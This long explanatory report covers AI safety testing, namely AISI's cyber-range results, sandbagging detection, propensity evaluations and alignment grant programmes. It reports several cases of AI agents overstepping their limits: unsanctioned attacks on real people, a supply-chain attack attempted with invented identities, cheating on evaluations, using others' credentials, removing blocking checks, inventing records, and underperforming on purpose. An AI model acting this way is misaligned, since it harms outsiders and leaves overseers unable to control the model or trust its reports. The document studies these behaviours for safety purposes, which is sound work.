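Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out a twelfth run that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, the figure reported in headlines, but its median time was 15.4 hours.

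With samples this small, two equally good models could easily score 6 and 3 out of 10 by luck, so the spring results don't show that Claude Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. Twelve successes in twelve runs are more informative. At 95% confidence, the true success rate could be as low as about 78%, but that is still higher than any of the spring results, and the twelve runs were on a much harder network.

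How the models succeeded may matter more than the score. They formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Engineers confining a model can close only the escape routes they know about, and a model that does original research may find others.

### How fast the ability grows

AISI measures the pace of progress with time horizons, a method it takes from METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, where length means the time a human expert would need. In AISI's setup, for example, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons:

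H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and d is the doubling time in months.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon's doubling time was eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over two years, the horizon grows eightfold at the first rate and about 34-fold at the second. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or part of a faster trend. By December it was less cautious, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes it as seeing no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

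The estimated doubling time is 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model keeps it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks imply a similar doubling time of about 4.2 months.

The human times behind the estimate are less reliable. AISI timed experts on a little over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. If all the estimates were too long by the same proportion, correcting them would shrink every horizon equally and leave the doubling time unchanged. But errors that grow with the length of the task would change it. AISI has only a few human timings for its six longest tasks, and the newest models' horizons depend heavily on those tasks.

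### Getting a model's best performance

AISI has used its own cyber tasks to measure how much elicitation helps. Its staff spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and scaffold for one model, and the model's success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points. With these improvements, the model also needed only about 13% as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) to reach a 25% success rate.

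A token limit can make a model seem much less able than it is. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it measures time horizons, so it can compare old and new models. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million, about 29 times as many. In the earlier range tests, AISI allowed up to 100 million and thought a higher limit would probably have improved the results further.

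AISI acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do. It often lacks the access needed to train a model further, limits the computing power models use, and does not always build a special scaffold. To address this, it employs elicitation specialists and presents its results as minimums. For example, it described the Zero Energy findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is honest, but minimums are less helpful to someone deciding whether a model is safe, who needs to know the most the model could do.

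Elicitation would also fail if a model performed badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models can do this when told to, sometimes subtly. It has tried to detect sandbagging by having another AI model read their output and by looking for signs of deception in their internal activity. Both methods became less accurate on a longer task that involved tools, possibly because deliberate failures look like genuine mistakes. AISI also searched more than 2,700 records of its past tests and found no case of a model reasoning about underperforming without being told to. This is reassuring about the models of 2025, but the search could only find intentions that the models had written down.

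### Tests that wear out

A test stops measuring progress once the best models pass all of it, and AISI's cyber tests are reaching that point within months. The longest task in its short-task suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same with five, and with the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

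Claude Mythos Preview was completing AISI's 12-hour tasks less than a year after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had a horizon of 16 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, going from 16 minutes to 12 hours would take about 26 months. Six tasks are too few to prove that Mythos Preview's horizon had reached 12 hours, but the jump was much larger than the trend implied.

Zero Energy stopped being a useful test even sooner. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it, but a model solved it the first time AISI used it. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* adds that progress outpaced AISI's forecasts even though the institute kept raising them throughout the year. Part of the problem is that ranges take a long time to build. If the length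 of tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it will have doubled by the end of a five-month project.

AISI responds by building harder tests. Once models succeed every time on an existing test, it can still compare them by speed and cost. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but the newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older model. Speed and cost do not measure how much harder a network either model could break into.

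### Simulated networks and real ones

AISI calls the Zero Energy results conservative, but this applies to the models' ability under the test conditions, several of which made the attack easier. AISI tested versions of the models without the safeguards that block hacking in the public products. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One built-in Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The models were supposed to break in from outside, but a mistake AISI made in setting up the network let them reach internal systems from the start, though they still had no passwords.

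Zero Energy was also small, with no cloud services, real users or forgotten old machines. It is hard to tell whether this made the attack easier or harder. A larger network has more to defend, and people and old machines are often its weakest points.

AISI said in May that it would add active defences to its ranges. Zero Energy partly does this with automated protection, but it still has no security team. The next version will correct the setup error, isolate parts of the network more strongly, and test models separately from outside and inside the network. These changes would show whether a model can gain initial access, but not whether it can avoid being caught by people looking for it.

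For now, the best guide to the security of real networks is the judgement of people who defend them. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks without human help, because the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds are weaker than Zero Energy's. He also expects open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to gain similar abilities during 2027. Developers cannot monitor or switch off the copies that other people run.

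The attack on Hugging Face provides a rough check on the simulations. GPT-5.6 Sol failed Zero Energy, AISI's hardest test, on every attempt, yet a small share of the agents in the attack ran on it. A model that fails the test can evidently still take part in a successful attack on a real company. The comparison is imperfect because the other agents ran on OpenAI's research model.

### What public testing added

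OpenAI had already rated both Astra models "critical", the highest level for cybersecurity in its own safety framework, and AISI regards its results as support for that rating. AISI added an independent measurement on a network that OpenAI had not designed, and a direct comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol.

AISI's clearest contribution is comparing models from different companies over time. A developer can test its own unreleased models, but seldom its rivals'. AISI gives the same tests to models from different developers, which is how it found the rise in self-replication scores and the doubling times for cyber tasks. When it compared safeguards, its specialists needed 10 minutes to get around one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to get around those of another model released six months later.

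The Trends Report does not name the models, so readers cannot tell which company had the weaker protections. AISI's 2026 posts on cyber ability do name the models. Some of this information would exist without public money, since METR, a non-profit, publishes trends across companies for software tasks. A non-profit would find it harder to replace the NCSC's work, which included reviewing the test network and interpreting the results for the organisations it advises.

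### Having an ability and using it

None of these tests shows that a model would attack a network or copy itself on its own initiative. AISI told the Astra models to break into Zero Energy, and they did. In December 2025, the institute had no evidence of any model spontaneously trying to replicate.

Capability tests provide the strongest evidence of safety when models fail them. A developer can then argue that a model is safe because it is unable to escape, without having to know how the model would behave if it had the chance. Each test the model passes weakens this argument, so the developer has to rely more on safeguards or on evidence that the model would not misuse its abilities. AISI's research agenda therefore also includes propensity evaluations, which study whether models try to preserve themselves or undermine the controls on them.

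## Testing what a model tends to do

In a propensity evaluation, testers give a model a task that would be easier to finish by overstepping its instructions. They repeat the task many times and use the share of runs in which the model oversteps as the estimated rate. Elicitation would spoil the result, because a model that breaks a rule after heavy encouragement may only be doing what the testers seemed to want.

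Testers can also search the records of capability evaluations for the same behaviour. AISI did so in July 2026 and found that every model it tested tried to cheat on at least some of its cyber evaluations, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to reach the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of tests.

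### Unsanctioned actions on the live internet

A week after publishing that result, AISI found a much more serious case on its own systems. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a machine running a cyber evaluation. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one and had run seven models on them, 122 times in total. It had given the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block hacking.

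In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and invented several identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI attributes 17 of the actions to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both GPT-5.6 Sol actions occurred in the same run, so Mythos 5 accounts for the other nine of the ten runs.

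| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual margin of error when failures are few:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

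Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The overall rate of 8.2% combines models with very different results. Mythos 5 overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. If it and GPT-5.6 Sol had the same tendency to overstep and the runs were independent, Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of the ten runs with overstepping only about 2% of the time. The other five models never overstepped, but they had few runs. If their 44 runs were split equally, each model had about nine. A model that oversteps 28% of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of getting through nine runs without overstepping.

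However, the runs were not fully independent. One agent publicly posted offers to collaborate with others on the same challenge and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a sustained effort by a single agent. Dependent runs carry less information, so the intervals in the table are too narrow. If the 122 runs carried only as much information as 61 independent runs, the overall interval would widen to between 3.6% and 17.8%.

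Several features of the test made overstepping more likely. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. The prompt listed the networks that agents could attack and several systems that they could not. But as OpenAI points out in its own account, the prompt included no instructions about what agents could do on the internet. AISI had not thought such instructions were clearly necessary for models with alignment training. The mistake in the prompt does not explain every case, since some agents overstepped even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

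### A simulation based on the incident

The July runs were a capability evaluation that happened to reveal a tendency. AISI then designed a propensity evaluation around the same behaviour and used it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 scenarios, run five times each. In these scenarios, the model is working on a hard cyber challenge, its earlier attempts have failed, and somebody seems to have left internet access on by accident.

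Most scenarios began with a compaction message, a summary of earlier work that lets an agent continue once it has filled its memory. This let the testers place a model late in a long task without running the early part. A second AI model, usually Anthropic's Opus 5, simulated the computers, websites and people, so no real system was at risk. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

The evaluation measured how often a model carried out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in outside software the target relies on. GPT-6 Astra did this in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios, never did.

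Chance is unlikely to explain this difference. The five runs of each scenario resemble each other, so the 500 runs give less information than 500 independent runs would. But even if they gave only as much as 100 independent runs, the interval would be about 21% to 39% for GPT-6 Astra and about 3% to 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A few extreme scenarios do not explain the difference either. AISI picked out the ten scenarios that had most often led GPT-6 Astra to attack in early testing, and it attacked in 26 of 50 runs on those. Its average on the other 90 scenarios must still have been about 27% or more.

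AISI then added a sentence to the instructions for those ten scenarios, stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. GPT-6 Astra attacked in only 4 of 49 runs. Unclear instructions therefore explain most of the attacks in these scenarios, and a user can easily fix that. The four remaining attacks are more worrying because the model broke a plain instruction. With so few runs, the true rate could be from 3% to 19%.

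GPT-6 Astra also asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs on the ten scenarios. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking for permission could make an agent safer, but only if a person is there to answer the request.

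In this comparison, as in many propensity evaluations, ability and tendency are hard to separate. Some runs ended because the model got stuck early in the attack and ran out of turns. A less capable model will get stuck more often, so part of the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol may reflect skill. Both rates would probably have been higher if the runs had been longer.

### What this implies for ordinary use

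Neither study estimates how often a model attacks somebody in ordinary use. The agents were told to hack something, the task often looked impossible, and the classifiers were off. Few customers ask for anything similar, and commercial products keep their classifiers on. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, but did not measure how much. If classifiers stopped 95% of attacks, for example, the 29.2% rate would fall to about 1.5%, and would still apply only to a rare kind of task.

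The conditions are closer to those inside a developer or a testing institute, where staff run powerful models without the usual safeguards. OpenAI's agents were running under such conditions when they attacked Hugging Face. AISI also warns that capable agents could cause harm by exceeding their authority when they are used for internal research or given privileged access.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office settings. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did.

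Both sets of results can be correct, because a model's tendencies depend on the situation. A model may respect limits in most work and break them when it has run out of legitimate options. Developers also train models against the failures they already know, so a new outside test can find a weakness that the developer's own tests miss. Socket adds that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the unfavourable independent findings, although the system card, the technical document on the model's safety, included them. This is a good argument for funding independent tests, since anyone who read only the announcement would have concluded that GPT-6 Astra was simply the safer model.

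### How many clean runs are enough

A developer would like to show that a dangerous behaviour practically never happens. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly, and statisticians call the result the rule of three. A hundred clean runs show only that the rate is probably below 3%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean runs. If one run fails, they need about 47,000 runs in total.

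Such a low rate can still matter, because a model that carries out a million tasks a day and fails once in 10,000 will fail 100 times a day. Testing for it is expensive but not prohibitively so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's Zero Energy range cost $168, and at that price 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million. Those runs would test only one model on one kind of task, and the next model would need new runs.

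Even 30,000 clean runs prove little if the test differs from real use. Suppose the test includes no impossible tasks, but 1% of real tasks are impossible and the model oversteps in 10% of those. The model then oversteps in at least 1 in 1,000 real tasks, ten times the limit the test seemed to establish. Running the same test more times would make testers more confident in that limit without correcting it.

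Testers can reduce this problem by covering more situations, and AISI's September study shows how incidents can help them do so. But AISI designed the study around a failure that had already occurred. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they looked for one specific type of behaviour in a limited set of scenarios and are very unlikely to have found every relevant kind. According to Help Net Security, AISI says that how to find failures that earlier models never showed is an urgent and open technical question.

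### When a model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently in tests than in use because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually measure this evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run.

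Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that OpenAI, in a 3 December 2026 post on measuring alignment, wrote that models' ability to detect evaluations grows with each generation. Newer models may therefore recognise test settings that seemed realistic to earlier ones.

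Counting a model's written remarks about being tested probably understates how often it recognises a test, since it can do so without mentioning it. Anthropic accepts in its 2026 Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. Tools can also miss written remarks. Souly and colleagues found that their tools sometimes overlooked GPT-6 Astra's statements that the environment was simulated, because its reasoning differed so much from that of earlier models.

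*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study at OpenAI, compared six models' results on a test of whether agents respect warnings with their behaviour in similar situations in real use. The real-use cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six models did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although one would expect a model to behave better when it knows that someone is watching.

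The models mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases. But what they thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than whether they noticed it. Infobae reports that models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, so a model that expected it would have reason to treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it.

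This could have been a coincidence, since models that guess well may also behave well, so Hsu and Arnesen changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the correct purpose raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a wrong one lowered it, so beliefs about the purpose affect behaviour. The study covers only six models and matches test cases to real ones only approximately.

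A small experiment outside OpenAI suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. Adding a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher calls the work very tentative because it took only a couple of days and relies on a single setting. The added line also hinted at what the test measured, so the result does not necessarily contradict the OpenAI study.

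Evaluation awareness can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, and testers can't correct for it by adding a fixed margin. It also makes models harder to compare. In the OpenAI study, the gap between test and use was 27 points larger for one model than for another, so two models could score 27 points apart in the test and behave equally well in use. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were only 23 points apart in AISI's simulation. The two studies used different tests, so the OpenAI result doesn't refute AISI's finding, but it is a reason not to treat AISI's ranking of the two models as settled.

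AISI considers evaluation awareness the main limitation of its September study. GPT-6 Astra often wrote that its surroundings might not be real, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. The transcripts suggest that it raised such doubts more often than the older models did, which may explain part of its higher attack rate. However, Souly and colleagues suspect that the doubts were sometimes an excuse. In one case, the model called a 64-character string fake on the grounds that it had 63 characters. It also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. AISI adds that leaving the permitted scope is a failure to follow instructions whether or not the setting is simulated.

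### Making tests more realistic

The most direct remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. AISI improved its simulation after noticing that models were aware of being tested in early versions. It gave the model simulating the environment tools to handle details it had been getting wrong, and let it redo a response when the tested model spotted a mistake. Business Standard reports that Anthropic builds scenarios from real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. OpenAI has based a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. If that many independent tasks produced no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate below 1 in 18,000 with 95% confidence.

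These improvements help, but the evidence suggests that their benefits do not last. GPT-6 Astra still found errors in AISI's improved simulation. OpenAI warns that a model can recognize a test made from real conversations if the simulated parts contain inconsistencies. Testers will have to keep rebuilding their scenarios as models improve, so keeping tests realistic will be a recurring expense.

Realism also conflicts with safety. AISI's July runs involved real websites and people, so nobody could dismiss the results as the product of a crude simulation, but the runs also exposed outsiders to harm. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case and to monitor cyber evaluations as they run.

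### Studying a model's internal workings

A second remedy is to look at the computations inside a model instead of relying on what it writes. In principle, researchers could find the internal activity that occurs when the model recognizes a test, suppress it and run the test again. If the model then behaved differently, recognizing the test had been affecting the result. This could work even if the model's output never mentioned being tested.

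The method needs access to the model's internals and a reliable way to interpret them. AISI's search for signs of sandbagging inside models worked less well on a longer task, and agents cause the most concern on long tasks. OpenAI also sees a need for auditing techniques that go beyond a model's written reasoning, but these techniques are still a research goal and not yet a dependable check.

### Evidence from real use

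Records of real use largely avoid the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. They are also plentiful enough to reveal rare failures. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between how models behave in tests and in real use, which would show whether a particular test predicts real behaviour.

With millions of tasks in the records, another AI model usually has to search them for failures. If one task in 10,000 contains a real violation and that model wrongly flags one harmless task in 1,000, people will have to sort through about ten false alarms for every real violation. The records also cover only what users have asked for so far, so the model being tested may never have had the chance to do something dangerous.

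OpenAI's December post also describes adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a lot of computing power search for ways to make a model misbehave. According to Infobae, models in these audits used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were blocking their progress, and invented records without telling the user. OpenAI cautions that such audits do not show how common a failure is in real use, and that their results depend on the auditor's access and resources. It argues for combining them with fixed tests and observation. This seems right, since audits find kinds of failure that the other methods can then count.

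A public institute can run its own fixed tests and audits, but it depends on developers for records of real use. OpenAI could compare Codex sessions with its tests because it holds the logs, and AISI would need the company to share them. Even with better access, monitoring has limits. Uuk and colleagues recommend monitoring after release and systems for reporting incidents, but warn that in the most severe cases nobody may be able to detect the failure or recover from it.

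## Public grants for alignment research

Tests can show that a model oversteps its instructions, but researchers still have to find ways to prevent it. Governments fund some of that work through grants to universities, non-profits and start-ups. One of the largest programmes is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had grown to more than £27 million (about $36 million). Part of the money comes from companies and philanthropists.

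### How the Alignment Project chose its projects

AISI began by writing research questions. The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas* sets two broad goals: preventing AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and designing systems that do not attempt them. AISI then split these goals into questions for particular disciplines, so that an economist or a mathematician could find a problem to work on without already knowing alignment research. On the forum LessWrong, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately picked areas that AI safety researchers underrate. This makes sense for a public funder because developers already pay for the more popular areas.

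Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. According to the Alignment Project's *How to apply*, applicants first sent a short expression of interest, which reviewers judged on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team. AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who spent four weeks helping turn the idea into a full proposal with a budget. A panel that did not include the sponsors then assessed the proposals.

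AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101, about one in eight, and funded 60 of those. Most rejections came at this first stage, for which the timetable allowed one week. Unusual ideas that were hard to explain briefly were probably the most likely to be rejected there.

The Alignment Project's five criteria don't include whether the research would have happened anyway. AISI's *Grants* says that proposals to its smaller Challenge Fund, which gives £50,000 to £200,000 per project, should offer research that would not otherwise occur. The Alignment Project could use the same test to avoid replacing private money.

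The grants range from £50,000 to £1 million and average £450,000, with £27 million spread across 60 projects. Recipients can also get cloud computing, credits for using commercial AI models, and advice from AISI's researchers. AISI pays monthly in arrears once a team has reported on its milestones, and advances money only in exceptional cases. This protects taxpayers, but it means a small team needs savings to cover its first salaries. At the end, each team submits a report on its findings, and AISI checks whether it delivered what it had agreed to.

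The first grants went to projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026). The Alignment Project lists 16 backers:

- **Governments and research bodies:** AISI, UK Research and Innovation, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR.
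- **Companies:** OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic.
- **Philanthropies and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said its money would not influence which projects are chosen. Gifts from developers still raise a question about independence.

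### The second round

In February 2026 the British government said a second round would open that summer. By mid-August, the Alignment Project was telling applicants it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants.

AISI gave no reason there, but it had lost several of the people who ran the first round. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, and members of its alignment team left to found Resolution, a non-profit that aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that the philanthropic funder confirmed the money six weeks after their first conversation. Of the $160 million, $108 million is certain and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs.

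That one private grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* calls it the funder's largest AI safety grant ever. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from launch to announce its awards. Comparing the two on speed favours the private funder, because backing one team with a well-known leader is much quicker than choosing fairly among 800 unfamiliar applicants. Public money may also have helped create Resolution. Its founders say they joined forces partly because AISI's alignment team had worked well with Timaeus, the research group the other founders came from.

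### What the grants have paid for

Some projects continue work on problems that AISI has met in its own tests. The ELLIS Institute (2026) in Tübingen received two years of funding for five full-time researchers to study evaluation awareness. They plan to publish datasets, tools for measuring it and methods for reducing it, all free to use. The results could directly improve AISI's tests.

Other projects are more speculative. LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded, is developing what it calls Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checking component to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive anyone. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are working on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's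 weights during training. With current optimisers, nobody can predict which of many possible models training will produce. The results of Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser follow a known probability distribution, which might let developers steer training towards safer models. The project will test whether this works at a meaningful scale.

Two papers from September 2026 give an idea of what the money buys. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study sandbagging with the economics of incentives. In their model, the right action depends on some fact about the world, θ. A person wants the AI's action, a, to match that fact, while the AI prefers to be off by some amount b, its bias:

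person's payoff = −(a − θ)²

AI's payoff = −(a − θ − b)²

An AI with complete freedom chooses a = θ + b, and the person loses b². To limit this loss, the person tests the AI before deciding which actions to permit. The AI can fail a test on purpose, but it cannot pass one beyond its ability.

Whether testing helps depends on how a model's ability is related to its bias. If more capable models are less biased, the person wants to give them more freedom. A capable model then gains nothing by hiding its ability, and the person does as well as if they had known the model's ability and bias from the start. If more capable models are more biased, the person wants to restrict them, so they hide their ability. Testing then achieves nothing, and the best policy is to allow every model the same actions.

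This is a problem for developers because their safety frameworks generally add restrictions as models become more capable, which would give a model that preferred to avoid them a reason to underperform. Bergemann and colleagues stress that the paper is preliminary and its examples deliberately simple. The theory also assumes that an AI's choices are consistent enough to describe as pursuing a goal, which may not be true of current models. It can help testers decide where to look for sandbagging, but it does not prevent sandbagging.

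The other paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), is closer to current practice. It tests alignment midtraining, in which a developer further trains a partly trained model on large numbers of documents describing how an AI should behave. Developers hope the model will apply these principles in situations that its later training does not cover. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving supported the work.

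Researchers invented a world in which a model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained one model on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit favoured the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour profit, the rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the second model still endorsed the charter about as often as the first, so a person who only talked to it would not have noticed the change.

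In another experiment, the later training included demonstrations of five of the charter's seven rules. Midtraining raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another, so the models still broke those rules about half the time or more. The largest model had about 110 billion parameters, and the researchers had to rely on what is publicly known about midtraining. Developers may have better private methods, in which case they could easily publish a similar test.

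### Other public programmes

Most other governments either spend less on this kind of research or mix it with much broader AI programmes.

| Programme | Amount | Method | Relevance to loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA, UK) | £59 million at launch | Funds teams working on mathematical proofs of safety | Direct, but unproven for general-purpose models |
| National Science Foundation (US) | Over $700 million a year for all AI research | University grants and shared computing | Mostly indirect |
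| DARPA (US) | No sum in the 2025 AI Action Plan | Proposed programme on understanding, controlling and hardening AI systems | Direct |
| CIFAR (Canada) | C$1 million | Four projects within the Alignment Project | Direct |
| EU AI Office | About €9 million | Contracts for technical help with evaluation | Direct in part |
| Digital Trust Centre (Singapore) | S$50 million from 2022 | A university research centre, now the national AI safety institute | Mostly indirect |

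ARIA is a British agency that funds high-risk research. In its Safeguarded AI programme, people write a mathematical description of part of the world and of the outcomes they will accept. An AI system must then prove that its plan stays within those limits, and a separate program checks the proof. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists specialists in formal verification, the field that produces such proofs for software, and in category theory, a branch of pure mathematics. If this worked, people would not need to trust the AI. But a proof covers only what the description includes, and nobody has an adequate description of a company's network, let alone an economy. The approach is therefore more promising for something like a power grid than for a general assistant.

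The United States has the most money, but its commitment is the least clear. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with CAISI and the National Science Foundation (NSF). These subjects are central to loss of control, but the plan included no budget for the programme.

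NSF, the main federal funder of university computer science, invests more than $700 million a year in AI. The agency now calls the field "super intelligence", following a presidential order of 29 September 2026. NSF's *Super Intelligence* presents the investments mainly as a source of discoveries, their commercial use, a trained workforce and American competitiveness. In 2023, NSF and Open Philanthropy started a $20 million programme on safe learning systems, equal to less than 3% of NSF's current annual spending on AI.

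Some American defence money reaches alignment researchers. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), which reproduces the July attack and draws lessons for alignment testing, acknowledges a grant from the Army Research Laboratory. The paper appeared in September, about two months after the attack, so a public grant can support quick work if the researchers already have the money.

American grants are also exposed to politics. For 2026, the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion. Congress largely refused and provided $8.75 billion, but the White House proposed deep cuts to science again for 2027. Such proposals can do harm even when Congress rejects them, because a university laboratory that fears losing half its funding will hesitate to take on a doctoral student for five years.

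Canada joined the British programme instead of creating its own. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that four Canadian projects will receive up to C$165,000 a year each. If all four drew the maximum, the $1M would last about a year and a half. Researchers at Amii, an institute in Alberta, lead two of the projects, which aim to make advanced AI more trustworthy and secure (Amii, 2026). By joining, Canada gets AISI's reviewers and advisers without recruiting its own, which is good value for a small programme.

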